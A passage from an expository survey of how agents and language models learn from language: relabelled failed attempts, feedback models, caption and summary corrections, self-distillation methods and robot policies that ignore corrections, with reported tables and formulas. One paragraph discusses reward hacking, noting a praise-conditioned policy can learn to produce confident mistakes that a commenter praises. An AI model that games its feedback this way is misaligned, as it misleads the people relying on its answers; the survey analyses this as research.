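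Ding collected 3,000 failed and 500 successful attempts at tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites. One language model identified what each failed attempt had achieved and wrote a request that fitted it, and a second model from a different developer checked the result. The checks accepted 71.5 per cent of the failed attempts, at a total cost of $2.98. Training on the accepted attempts and the successes raised the success rate on new WebArena tasks by 7.6 to 8.7 percentage points over training on the successes alone. Using the same failures with their original requests gave results 12 to 13 points lower than using the relabelled ones, so the extra data doesn't explain the gain. The models Ding trained, including GPT-4o, date from 2024, and stronger agents have fewer failures to relabel.

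ECHO, a 2025 method by Hu and colleagues, rewrites the steps of an attempt as well as its goal. In Ding's comparison, a version of ECHO adapted for training did worse, possibly because rewriting can add reasoning errors. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) uses relabelled attempts to write a knowledge base for the agent. A failed attempt provides notes on what went wrong, and relabelling it with a request that it does fulfil also provides notes on what to do. Relabelling raised success on all the benchmarks tested.

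### Picking out the useful steps

Relabelling keeps the whole trajectory and changes the instruction. One can also keep the instruction and discard the useless part of the trajectory. On the way to the shelf, finding and lifting the mug were useful steps towards the sink, and only the last stretch was wrong. Zhong, Misra and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models*, use a language model to make this distinction. Because it can't watch the agent, they first put the trajectory into words:

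1. A policy trained on demonstrations attempts the tasks, and a program turns its observations into text. For street images, the program matches parts of the picture to phrases such as "a large white billboard".
2. GPT-4 reads stretches of 20 steps with the instruction and lists the steps that helped.
3. A much smaller model, the language feedback model, learns to predict these verdicts for single steps.
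4. The policy makes new attempts and learns to imitate the steps that the small model approves, along with the original demonstrations.

Unlike the captions described earlier, which earned the agent a bonus for novelty, the text here only lets GPT-4 read the trajectory. The verdict in step 2 is a judgement about progress, so this method does more than describe what the agent did.

Zhong and colleagues tested it on household tasks in ALFWorld, science experiments in ScienceWorld and navigation through Google Street View images in Touchdown. The table gives the share of test tasks completed.

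| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Touchdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 62.6% | 45.8% | 57.5% |
| With actions suggested by GPT-4 | 56.0% | 39.0% | 58.0% |
| With steps approved by the feedback model | 64.1% | 47.1% | 59.7% |
| The same, after one round of practice in the test environments | 74.6% | 49.3% | 62.8% |
| After two rounds | 76.5% | 50.4% | 63.5% |

GPT-4 had the same output limit in the second and third rows. GPT-4 was better at recognising a useful action than at choosing one, especially in ScienceWorld, where the agent has many possible actions. Most of the gain came from practice in the test environments, which required no further demonstrations or calls to GPT-4. In Touchdown, the small model's judgements agreed poorly with GPT-4's, with an F1 score of 43.9 compared with 93.2 in ALFWorld, so it is less clear how much good judgement contributed there.

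### Behaviour the agent never produces

A robot that always takes the mug to the shelf will never get a description of taking it to the sink. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the exploratory policy, their agent's success rate was zero in navigation and 0.2 per cent in word modification. Using only the exploratory policy gave 29.4 and 55.7 per cent, and mixing it equally with the agent's own policy gave 32 and 88 per cent. Part of the agent's success therefore came from someone's prior knowledge of sensible behaviour. Xu and colleagues likewise report that their method has little to learn from when the robot keeps repeating the same movement.

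Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire (2024), in *Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback*, proved how severe this problem can be. They score each response by the probability that the teacher would describe it with the original instruction. For any learning algorithm, there is a situation in which regret, the total shortfall from the best responses, grows over *T* rounds at least in proportion to

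$$\sqrt{K\,T}$$

where *K* is the number of possible responses. To bring the average shortfall per round below a given level, the agent therefore needs a number of rounds proportional to *K*. In the earlier example of ten choices with four options each, *K* is about a million.

This is consistent with the logarithm in the earlier theorem because that theorem counts batches of unlimited size and requires descriptions that distinguish every action, while the worst case here has only two instructions for all *K* responses.

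Real descriptions usually depend on a few features of a trajectory, such as which object moved and where it ended up. Misra and colleagues express this as

$$p_T(\ell \mid \tau, s) = f(\ell)^{\top} g(\tau, s)$$

where *f* and *g* are vectors with *d* entries. If the agent knows *g*, it only has to learn how words relate to these features. Their algorithm, LORIL, favours responses that seem right or whose features are still unfamiliar, and its regret depends on *d* instead of *K*. It also beat simpler methods in an experiment with images and sentences where this assumption didn't hold exactly.

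### Wrong descriptions

Wrong descriptions teach the agent wrong meanings, but occasional errors do less damage than consistent ones. Suppose the robot takes the mug to the shelf in 95 of 100 attempts and to the sink in 5, and the describer mistakes the shelf for the sink one time in ten. About 14.5 attempts are then labelled "sink", but only 5 of them ended at the sink. A robot that imitates those attempts will take the mug to the sink 34 per cent of the time when asked to. If it then trains only on fresh attempts at the same request, this rises to 84 per cent, and to 98 per cent after another round. But if the describer calls the shelf a sink every time, the robot stays at 5 per cent however long it trains.

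Cideron and colleagues found a similar tolerance for random errors. They swapped each of the four attributes in a description, such as colour or size, with a probability of 50 per cent. Only about 6 per cent of the descriptions remained fully correct, yet the agent performed 80 per cent as well as it did with perfect descriptions.

Checks can remove some errors before training. Ding's second model reduced the share of wrong labels from 5.9 to 2.9 per cent. In Xu and colleagues' system, removing either the "Nothing" or the "unsure" option slowed learning. A second model can't catch a mistake that both models make.

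Sometimes the describer can't observe enough to describe the agent's behaviour correctly. In word modification, the teacher sees the words but not the pattern used to change them. If the agent changes "embolden" to "emboldec", the teacher may say that it replaced the last letter with c, when the agent's pattern replaces every n with c. The description fits this word but not the pattern, so the agent would learn a false meaning for "last letter". Nguyen and colleagues therefore showed the teacher five words changed by the same pattern. A second example, "now" becoming "cow", is enough to rule out the description about the last letter.

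## Correcting faulty behaviour with language

A correction such as "You let go too early" refers to a single attempt, which the agent will never repeat exactly. A training method has to generalise the correction to later attempts, when the speaker is no longer there to comment.

### Remarks on captions turned into reward

In *Teaching Machines to Describe Images via Natural Language Feedback*, Ling and Fidler (2017) worked with a network that captions photographs phrase by phrase. Crowdworkers checked 9,000 captions and found errors in 5,150. For 4,174 of these, they wrote remarks about one mistake at a time, such as "There is a dog on a sidewalk, not a cat." They also marked the faulty phrase and replaced it.

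During reinforcement learning, the network keeps producing new captions for the same photograph. Ling and Fidler therefore trained a second network to apply the old remark to each new caption. It receives the remark and the caption, but not the photograph, and classifies every phrase as correct (+1), wrong (−1) or not relevant to the remark (0). After the remark about the dog, "a cat" gets −1, "a dog" gets +1 and "on a sidewalk" gets 0. The reward for a phrase *p* in caption *y* is

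$$r(p) = r_{\text{caption}}(y) + \lambda\, f(p, y, \text{remark})$$

The first term measures how much the whole caption overlaps with human-written captions. The second, weighted by λ, shows the learner which phrase to change.

The second network correctly classified about 75 per cent of phrases when given remarks it had not seen. The captioning network improved only slightly on a combined measure of overlap with human captions. Its score started at 104.1 and rose to 104.9 after reinforcement learning with one human caption per image. Using the crowdworkers' corrected captions where they were available gave 105.5, and adding the remarks gave 106.0. The remarks may have added so little because they mostly repeated what was already in the corrected captions. When a word needed replacing, about nine in ten remarks named the right one.

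### Rewriting the output and training on the result

A large language model can apply a remark by itself, so it doesn't need a second network to interpret it. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, used this ability to improve summaries of Reddit posts:

1. A model summarises a post, and a person writes feedback on the summary.
2. The model receives the post, the summary and the feedback, and writes 20 revised summaries, called refinements.
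3. A program picks the refinement whose embedding is closest to that of the feedback.
4. GPT-3 trains to produce the chosen refinement from the post alone.

Because the feedback is missing from the input in step 4, the model learns to write the better summary at the first attempt.

Step 2 fails if the model can't apply feedback. To test this, the researchers asked models to remove up to three named offensive words from a sentence containing up to ten. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, produced exactly the right sentence 38.5 per cent of the time. The smaller versions did so at most 8.7 per cent of the time.

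After training with only 100 pieces of feedback, the model produced summaries that evaluators preferred to the Reddit users' own in 51 per cent of comparisons. The figure for a model trained on the unrevised summaries was 44 per cent. The test covered 100 posts, and each figure has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

### The objective and its shortcut

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, repeated the experiment with 5,000 posts and gave the method a theoretical basis. They assume an ideal distribution over outputs *y* for each input *x*, in which better outputs are exponentially more probable:

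$$p^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\beta R(x, y)\big)$$

*R* measures quality, and β sets how strongly the distribution favours it. The model π<sub>θ</sub> should come as close to this distribution as possible. Nobody can sample from it directly, so the researchers sample *N* refinements from the procedure above and weight them:

$$L(\theta) \approx -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \omega_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x), \qquad \omega_i = \frac{p^{*}(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}$$

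Here *q* is the probability that the procedure would produce this refinement. Dividing by *q* corrects for the fact that the procedure produces some refinements more often than others. If it produces one type of summary ten times as often as another that is equally good, each example of the common type should count a tenth as much.

But *q* can't be calculated, because it depends on every first summary the model might have written and every remark a person might have made about it. The researchers therefore assume that *q* is the same for all refinements, on the grounds that good human feedback makes them all about equally good. The weights then depend only on *R*. They also let β grow without limit, which puts all the weight on the best refinement *y*\*:

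$$L(\theta) \approx -\log \pi_\theta(y^{*} \mid x)$$

This is ordinary imitation of one chosen text. Because of the assumption, training also favours the kinds of summary the refining model tends to write.

### What the larger study found

Choosing *y*\* requires a usable estimate of *R*. The 2022 method, which selected the refinement whose embedding was most similar to that of the feedback, turned out to be no better than chance. Evaluators preferred its choice to a random refinement 48.3 per cent of the time. In the 2022 study, the researchers wrote the feedback themselves and often described what the summary should contain, so a good refinement resembled the feedback. The 5,000 new comments came from many annotators and were more varied, including some such as "This is too vague", which doesn't resemble a precise summary.

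The researchers instead asked a language model whether each refinement had incorporated the feedback, and used the probability of "yes" as the score. The highest-scoring refinements won 56 per cent of comparisons with randomly chosen ones. The longest refinements won 65 per cent, so the model's judgement was a weak guide to what the evaluators liked.

The trained model's summaries beat human ones in 31.3 per cent of comparisons, compared with 28.9 per cent for a model trained on human summaries and 27.3 per cent for one trained on the unrevised summaries. The human summaries were harder to beat than in 2022 because hired annotators had written them, and evaluators preferred these to Reddit users' own summaries 72 per cent of the time. But with only 100 pieces of feedback, the method did worse than the model that had written the first summaries, whereas in 2022 it had done better. The win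 rate reached 50.8 per cent only when the trained model wrote 64 summaries per post and a reward model trained on human comparisons picked the best.

The feedback itself explains only part of the improvement. Evaluators preferred a revised summary to the original 59.4 per cent of the time when the model was told only to improve it, and 63.9 per cent of the time when the model also had the feedback. Feedback had a clearer effect on whether the model corrected the specific fault. The model addressed the most important point in the feedback in 49.6 per cent of refinements when it had the feedback, and in 30.8 per cent when it did not.

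These studies used models from the GPT-3 generation, and the size threshold they found no longer holds. The 2026 experiments use models with about 8 billion parameters, which can often apply a correction. Researchers have since turned to getting models to keep the corrected behaviour after the correction is removed.

### Better second answers, unchanged first answers

A straightforward way to train a model on corrections is to let it answer, show it a critique, let it answer again and reward both answers. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that this improves the second answer but usually does little for the first. The model learns to use the critique in its prompt, but users don't supply one when they ask a new question.

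The learner was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters wrote the critiques. The table gives the success rate of the model's first answer, written without a critique. Both GRPO columns use ordinary rewards, but the model in the second column also trained on answers written after a critique.

| Task | Before training | GRPO, one answer | GRPO, two answers | Self-distillation | Feedback prediction |
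|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (working out who is lying) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |

Training on two answers greatly improved the first answer in Binary Matrix but made no noticeable difference to it in the other three tasks.

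The last two columns are Song and colleagues' own methods. Self-distillation treats the second answer as a response to the original question, as Scheurer and colleagues did with refinements. It also uses the reward to decide how strongly to reinforce each one. With *x* for the question, *y*<sub>0</sub> for first answers and *y*<sub>1</sub> for second answers, the update follows

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1^i \mid x)\big], \qquad A_i = R(x, y_1^i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R(x, y_0^j)$$

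The subtracted average is the first answers' average reward, and this choice matters most when the critiques work well. Suppose two of eight first answers are correct, and after the critiques all eight second answers are. GRPO would normally compare the second answers with each other, so their advantages would all be zero and the model would learn nothing from them. Subtracting the first answers' average of 0.25 instead gives each second answer an advantage of 0.75. A wrong second answer would get −0.25 and become less probable. Imitating only the correct second answers, which is closer to Scheurer and colleagues' method, worked less well.

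Strictly, this update also needs importance weights, because the model wrote the second answer with a critique in its prompt. The exact weight is a product of ratios over every token, which causes the same problem as it did with relabelled robot attempts. Song and colleagues dropped the weights and accepted some bias. Versions that kept the weights were unstable, even with limits on their size.

Feedback prediction uses the critique as a text to learn from. Alongside the usual two-answer training, the model learns to write the critique that its answer received:

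$$\max_\theta\; J_{\text{two answers}} - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log \pi_\theta(\text{critique} \mid x, y)\Big]$$

A model that solves 5.8 per cent of the puzzles needs about 17 attempts for each success, and the reward provides little information about the failures. A critique gives the model something to learn from each failure. The researchers argue that learning to predict criticism leads to better answers because it improves the network's internal representation of the task, on which the answers also depend. The model can also criticise its own answers at run time, although the benefit levels off after a few rounds.

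The content of the critiques mattered. Self-distillation did clearly worse when Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a statement of only whether the model's answer was correct. However, the model writing the critiques was almost 30 times larger than the learner, so some of the gain may come from the larger model's knowledge of how to solve the puzzles. The gains in mathematics were also much smaller. On AIME24, a competition test with 30 questions, the best method improved on ordinary GRPO by 3 points, which is less than one question.

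### Scoring each token with the correction in view

Song and colleagues' form of self-distillation requires a second answer, but SDPO, the method Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) present in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, does not. SDPO adds the feedback to the model's prompt and compares the probability the model gives each token of its first answer with and without the feedback.

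In one example, a user asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to *n*. The model writes `range(1, n + 1)`, and the user replies "Don't include n." The student is the model without this feedback, and the teacher is the same model with the feedback in its prompt. With the feedback, the "+" after *n* becomes much less probable, while most other tokens remain as probable as before.

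SDPO uses these differences as advantages. For answer *i* at position *t*, the two methods compare as follows:

$$A^{\text{GRPO}}_{i,t} = r_i - \text{mean}(r), \qquad A^{\text{SDPO}}_{i,t}(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f_i, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

Here *f<sub>i</sub>* is the feedback, *y<sub>i,<t</sub>* is the answer up to that position, and *v* is any token that could come next. The GRPO formula leaves out the division by the standard deviation, as Hübotter and colleagues do.

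Suppose the student gives "+" a probability of 0.9 and a closing bracket 0.1, and the feedback reverses these figures. SDPO then assigns −2.2 to "+" and +2.2 to the bracket, and roughly zero wherever the feedback doesn't change the probabilities. GRPO would give every token in the answer the same value. SDPO can also learn when every answer in a group fails, which GRPO can't. Rereading takes much less time than writing, because the model can process all positions of an existing text at once.

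The main test used 131 programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench v6, with error messages and failed test cases as feedback. Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters solved 27.9 per cent of them before training, 41.2 per cent after GRPO and 48.8 per cent after SDPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final result with a quarter of the attempts.

The teacher in this experiment often received a successful solution from another attempt at the same problem, as well as the error output. After 60 training steps, accuracy was highest with both, at 48.3 per cent, compared with 42.6 per cent with a successful solution alone and 39.9 per cent with error output alone.

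SDPO also depends on the model's ability to work out from the feedback what went wrong. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it did worse than GRPO, and Hübotter and colleagues warn that misleading feedback could prevent learning.

### Practised problems and new ones

Hübotter and colleagues trained and tested the model on the same 131 problems, though they held back half of each problem's test cases for testing. In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained on half of the problems and tested on the other half. The table gives the change in accuracy after 200 steps, in percentage points.

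| Model | SDPO, practised problems with new test cases | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

So models trained with SDPO got much better at problems they had practised and slightly or considerably worse at others. Even on practised problems, GRPO overtook SDPO after about 160 steps with both Qwen3 models, whereas the original comparison had stopped at about 80. The 48.8 per cent result is real, but it doesn't show that the model became a better programmer.

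SDPO's earlier lead over GRPO in science questions and tool use was measured with a proper split between training and test questions. Adhinarta and colleagues found the two methods about equal on these tasks. But for four of the five subjects, training on that subject with SDPO lowered accuracy in the others by 7 to 17 points on average, while training with GRPO left it roughly unchanged. The teacher in these tasks had only another successful answer to compare with, so the results are weak evidence about learning from corrections.

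One explanation is that the teacher has information the student will lack. If an error message names the input on which a program failed, the teacher may favour code that handles that input, and the student learns to write it without learning how to find such cases. *DemoPSD* (2026) calls this privileged information leakage. A related problem is that training on every token can quickly narrow the range of solutions a model produces, as Robert and Qader (2026) report in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, their review of self-distillation for mathematics. Adhinarta and colleagues similarly found that the larger Qwen3 wrote fewer different programs per problem after SDPO than after GRPO.

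SDPO's formula has no reward, so a token can become more probable even if it leads to a wrong answer, whereas Song and colleagues give each second answer a reward before learning from it. Hübotter and colleagues tried adding GRPO's advantage to SDPO's, which helped their weakest model but slightly hurt the stronger ones. They compared the versions on problems the models had practised, where a preference for familiar solutions does no harm.

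Memorising is also harmless if the aim is to solve one particular problem. Hübotter and colleagues used SDPO on nine problems that the untrained model almost never solved, updating the model after each batch of failures. The model found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2 per cent of runs, compared with 41.5 per cent for repeated sampling from the unchanged model and 35.6 per cent for putting the feedback in the prompt without training.

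### Asking for an answer that deserves praise

SDPO uses the feedback to identify what to change in an answer. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, instead treat the feedback as a label for the kind of answer that receives it. As with rubrics, a single score would lose information, since "redundant but correct" and "compact but with many typos" could both become 0.8.

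Their feedback-conditional policy takes a comment *c* as an input, together with the instruction *x*. Ideally, the probability of an answer *y* is

$$\pi(y \mid x, c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y)$$

where π<sub>ref</sub> is the original model and *p*(*c* | *x*, *y*) is the probability that this answer would receive this comment. Suppose 60 per cent of a model's programs are correct but slow, 35 per cent are fast but faulty and 5 per cent are both correct and fast. A reviewer calls a program "correct and efficient" 80 per cent of the time if it is both, and 2 per cent of the time otherwise. If the policy is asked for a program that would earn this comment, the share of correct and fast programs rises from 5 to 68 per cent.

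During training, the model answers an instruction, a person or another model comments on the answer, and the model learns to reproduce that answer when the comment appears before the instruction. This is similar to relabelling a failed trip to the sink as a trip to the shelf, because a faulty answer is a good example of an answer that deserves criticism. At run time, the user replaces the comment with praise. Pure praise may be rare in the training data, so the model has to combine what it learned from comments like "correct but slow" and "fast but wrong". In a second stage, the model answers requests for praiseworthy output, receives comments on these new answers and trains on them.

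In Luo and colleagues' first experiments, their method matched or beat both GRPO and training on selected good answers. They present it as a way to avoid reward hacking, but it has a similar weakness because the policy learns what earns praise. If the commenting model praises confident mistakes, asking the policy for an answer that would earn praise will produce them. Tayal and colleagues raise the related concern that models trained to respond to full critiques may also learn to follow wrong ones.

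### Robots that do worse after a correction

Telling a robot to hold the mug until it is over the sink seems no harder than telling a language model to shorten a summary. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, tested whether vision-language-action models can use such advice. They collected failed attempts at four tabletop tasks in the robot simulator SIMPLER, then reran each from the same starting position in three ways:

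- A plain retry kept the instruction and changed only the random seed.
- A correction kept the original seed and added one or two sentences about that failure, such as advice to move the gripper further to the right before closing it.
- An inverted correction reversed the advice, for example from right to left.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the corrections from a video and a log of the robot's movements. The researchers checked 50 of them by hand and found that 44 identified the cause of the failure and that the robot could have carried out all 50.

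| Policies | Failures | Plain retry | Correction | Inverted correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three general policies, as released | 390 | 28.2% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| Two policies designed to follow instructions better, as released | 294 | 11.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |
| All five, retrained with ordinary instructions | 1,046 | 13.1% | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| All five, retrained with descriptions of movements | 963 | 14.4% | 12.1% | 9.6% |

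A correction more than halved the general policies' chance of success compared with a plain retry, and it hardly mattered whether the advice was correct or backwards. Park and colleagues used all 684 failures of the released policies to rule out two simple explanations, the choice of seed and the extra words. Plain retries with a new seed succeeded 20.9 per cent of the time, but corrections with the same new seed succeeded only 10.8 per cent of the time. They also tried a neutral sentence of similar length, which only asked the robot to follow the instruction and succeed. With the original seed, this gave a success rate of 19.7 per cent, so the harm came from the content of the advice.

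Advice during the task didn't help either. A vision-language model monitored each attempt and generated a comment when it detected a failure. With these comments, the general policies' average success rate fell from 69.4 to 68.2 per cent. When the model gave an instruction at every check, the rate fell to 56.5 per cent.

### One sentence for a whole demonstration

Park and colleagues attribute this failure to the training data. Each demonstration has a single instruction that stays the same while the robot approaches, grips and carries the object, so the policy gets few examples in which different words lead to different movements within the same task. Inattention to the correction doesn't seem to explain the failure. One policy's network gave the correction about as much attention as the task instruction, but correcting that policy still worked no better than having it retry.

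To test their explanation, the researchers retrained all five policies on the same demonstrations with additional text. They split each demonstration into segments and had a language model describe the robot's movement in each. This produced 272,662 sentences, such as an instruction to move down over the spoon and close the gripper. As a control, they also trained a group of policies on the original instructions alone.

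They then compared the robot's path after a correction with its path after the inverted version. If the correction mentioned the right, for example, the gripper should have been further to the right than after the inverted correction. The paths differed in the expected direction in 84 per cent of episodes for policies retrained with the descriptions and 53 per cent for the control group. Chance would give about 50 per cent. The typical difference in position was 1.7 centimetres, compared with less than 2 millimetres in the control group. Both groups had the same demonstrated movements, so the difference came from the text.

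Moving in the right direction didn't make the robot complete the task more often. Corrections no longer did much worse than retries, but they still didn't do better (last row of the table). Luck and the layout of the scene can decide the outcome of these short tasks, so Park and colleagues also built tasks in which the robot had to follow the advice. In one, an invisible barrier blocked one side of a carrot, and the instruction told the robot which side to approach from. No policy managed this, and whenever the carrot ended up on the plate, the gripper had passed over the barrier. When told to grip a particular end of the carrot or put a spoon on a particular half of a towel, the retrained policies did no better than chance.

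About 84 per cent of the new training sentences mention a direction of movement, but very few mention which side to approach an object from or which part to hold. The policies seem to have learned little beyond the kind of advice these sentences contain. The experiments cover short tasks on one simulated arm. Retraining changed both what the text described and how often it changed during a demonstration, so the experiments don't show which mattered more. Other robots do respond to advice on how to move, but according to Park and colleagues, they usually rely on a fixed set of commands learned in training.

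## How correction differs from the other uses

In 2022, Scheurer and colleagues used language to correct faulty behaviour. They contrasted this with earlier work in reinforcement learning, in which researchers had used language to specify tasks, drive exploration, infer reward functions, shape rewards, describe trajectories or train models through "strong supervision".

"Strong supervision" refers to the subtask names in the crafting game and the instruction list for *Montezuma's Revenge*. The label fits loosely, because both agents learned from reward and language only divided the task into steps. Scheurer and colleagues also distinguish feedback from explanations. An explanation gives the reason a labelled answer is right, while feedback describes how to improve an answer the model has produced.

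### Four questions about a sentence

The next table compares these uses on four points.

| Use | What the sentence is about | Depends on the agent's output? | Judges it? | What the learner must already be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specify the task | The outcome someone wants | No | No | Little, since reward can teach it the words |
| Drive exploration | What the agent sees | Yes, on where it has gone | No | Little, if a captioner or encoder groups similar scenes |
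| List the steps | The parts of the task | No | No | Recognise the end of a step, or learn to |
| Shape rewards | How to go about the task | No | No | Match sentences with actions or images |
| Infer rewards | What the speaker wants or values | Sometimes | Sometimes | Link words to features of outcomes |
| Describe trajectories | What the agent did | Yes | No | Behave in varied enough ways to produce useful descriptions |
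| Correct behaviour | A fault in one output, or its repair | Yes | Yes | Understand the remark and apply it to that output |

A correction always depends on the output and judges it, at least by implication. Some sentences that researchers use to infer rewards, such as "Not a good move", do the same, but a correction also identifies the fault or what to do about it.

This also helps to distinguish corrections from hints, even when both use the same words, such as "Hold the mug until it is over the sink". After the robot has dropped and broken a mug, the listener knows that the speaker objects to the release and can guess that the other movements were acceptable, because the speaker didn't mention them. A hint given before the robot acts provides no such evidence about its behaviour.

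Some hints also depend on what the agent has done. *LLF-Bench* (Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues, 2023) contains eight sets of problems in which an agent receives sentences instead of rewards. In one, the agent walks through connected rooms, and the feedback can name a door to avoid next. That advice depends on the room the agent has reached, but it isn't a criticism of how the agent got there. The benchmark has separate types of feedback for warnings about future actions and explanations of past mistakes.

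The last column of the table helps explain why correction developed late. BabyAI's agent and the agents that learned from descriptions of their behaviour all started without any English, but a learner has to understand a remark before it can use it to revise its own work. Cheng and colleagues consider this requirement the main reason learning from language feedback received little attention before large language models.

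### Cases on the border

A trajectory description can reveal a failure even if it contains no judgement. If the user asked the robot to put the mug in the sink, "the robot put the mug on the shelf" implies that the robot failed. But the listener has to compare the description with the request to work this out, and training on descriptions skips this comparison.

Feedback used for reward inference can contain a complete correction. Sumers and colleagues give the example of a robot that charges itself in the kitchen and is told "You should have gone to the living room". They call this kind of feedback a retrospective version of a command. Their method reduces the feedback to positive sentiment about the features of the better action and uses that to estimate what the speaker values. The robot may then choose the living room next time, but only because its estimate of the reward has changed.

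The remarks on photo captions in Ling and Fidler's work are harder to classify. A remark such as "There is a dog on a sidewalk, not a cat" contains both the error and its correction, yet Scheurer and colleagues list this work under reward inference. Sumers and colleagues describe it as using language "to correct captioning models". Both descriptions are defensible, because the remarks are corrections and the method turns them into rewards for single phrases. "Reward inference" is still a loose description, because the method doesn't estimate what the person who wrote the remark values in general.

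Converting feedback to reward changes how the model learns. After the remark about the dog, the captioning model receives a reward for "a dog" only if it generates that phrase, whereas a method that rewrites the caption puts "a dog" directly into the training data. When Ling and Fidler's crowdworkers chose replacement as the remedy, about nine in ten of their remarks named the wrong word and about as many named the right one, so most of these remarks contained what a rewriting method would need.

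A judgement can also remain text throughout training. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning*, replace the usual numerical estimate of a state's value with a written evaluation:

$$V^{L}_{\pi}(s) \approx G\big(\tau_1, \dots, \tau_K\big)$$

Here τ<sub>1</sub> to τ<sub>K</sub> are possible continuations from state *s* under policy π, and *G* is a language model that summarises what happens in them and why it is good or bad. In another step, a language model uses such evaluations of several candidate actions to choose the best one, and the policy then trains on the choice and the reasoning behind it. Like corrections, these evaluations depend on the agent's behaviour and judge it, but they concern what is likely to happen from a state rather than a fault in one particular attempt.

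### Three ways to learn from "not the blue one"

Suppose a user asks the kitchen robot for a mug. The cupboard contains a blue, a red and a white one. The robot reaches for the blue mug, and the user says "not the blue one".

The robot can treat this as an instruction by adding it to the original request, so that the goal becomes any mug that isn't blue. Röder and Eppe (2022), in *Language-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning to Solve Misunderstandings with Action Corrections*, trained a simulated robot arm to do this. When the arm interacted with the wrong object, a program added a remark such as "sorry, not the red one" to the instruction. The arm then had to follow the combined text, and earned the usual reward for reaching the right object.

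Half of the training episodes included such a remark. The arm learned to use the remarks, although learning to push the right one of three objects took millions of steps. Remarks that excluded an object were slightly harder to learn from than remarks that named the right one. With only two objects, the arm could succeed just by switching to the other one, so the tests with three objects are better evidence that it understood the words. Each result comes from three training runs.

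The robot can also treat "not the blue one" as evidence about the user's values. Suppose one user in ten dislikes blue things and would object to the blue mug 90 per cent of the time. Other users would object 15 per cent of the time, perhaps because the mug is dirty. The remark then raises the probability that this user dislikes blue from 10 to 40 per cent. The robot should be more careful about offering blue plates too, but the evidence is weak.

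To use the sentence as a correction, the robot tries again and takes the red mug. It then trains on the original request paired with this second attempt, leaving the sentence out. Scheurer and colleagues trained a language model on revised summaries in the same way.

| Treated as | What changes | Next request for a mug | Later request for a plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The goal of this attempt | The robot may take the blue mug again | No effect |
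| Evidence about rewards | The estimate of what the user values | The robot is less likely to choose blue | The robot is less likely to choose blue |
| Correction | The policy's response to this request | The robot is more likely to take the red mug | No intended effect |

The best choice depends on why the user objected. If the blue mug was dirty, the robot should avoid it only until it is clean. If the user keeps it for guests, the correction should last but not extend to plates. The words alone don't reveal the reason, so the robot needs more context or a follow-up question.

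### How much a correction can tell the learner

Luo and colleagues begin their argument for learning from text with Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, that any goal can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. The hypothesis can be true even if numbers are a slow way to teach a goal. Information theory gives a limit on how much the learner can gain from one piece of feedback.

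Suppose a language model writes an answer of 200 tokens and the only feedback is pass or fail. If the answer passes with probability *p*, this feedback carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \le 1 \text{ bit}$$

It reaches 1 bit only when both results are equally likely. If one answer in 20 passes, the average is 0.29 bits.

Now suppose the answer contains exactly one faulty token, and a remark *U* identifies its position *F*. The information that the remark gives about the position is at most

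$$I(F; U) \le H(F) \le \log_2 200 \approx 7.6 \text{ bits}$$

The remark reaches this limit if the learner considers all 200 positions equally likely, the speaker is always right and the learner always understands which token the speaker means. If the learner had already narrowed the fault to ten equally likely tokens, the remark would add 3.3 bits. If the speaker names the right token 75 per cent of the time and a random wrong one otherwise, the remark conveys 4.9 bits instead of 7.6.

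A correction can also carry more than 7.6 bits if it supplies the right token. If all 50,000 tokens in a vocabulary were equally likely, supplying the right one would add about 15.6 bits. But language models already give most tokens a very low probability. If the model gave the right token a probability of one in four, supplying it would add 2 bits.

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most 1 bit, but a score with many possible values can carry more. In principle, a reward of 0.137 could encode token 137. Ordinary reinforcement learning cannot decode such a message, because it uses the reward only to make an answer more or less probable.

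Real corrections often provide much less usable information than these calculations suggest. An answer may have several faults, or it may leave something out, in which case there is no token to point to. Remarks like "This is too vague" don't identify a position. Even a precise remark is useless to a model that can't apply it, as was the case with the small GPT-3 models. And knowing where the mistake was in one answer does little to help the model with the next unless it also learns what kind of mistake it made.

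### When richer feedback saves attempts

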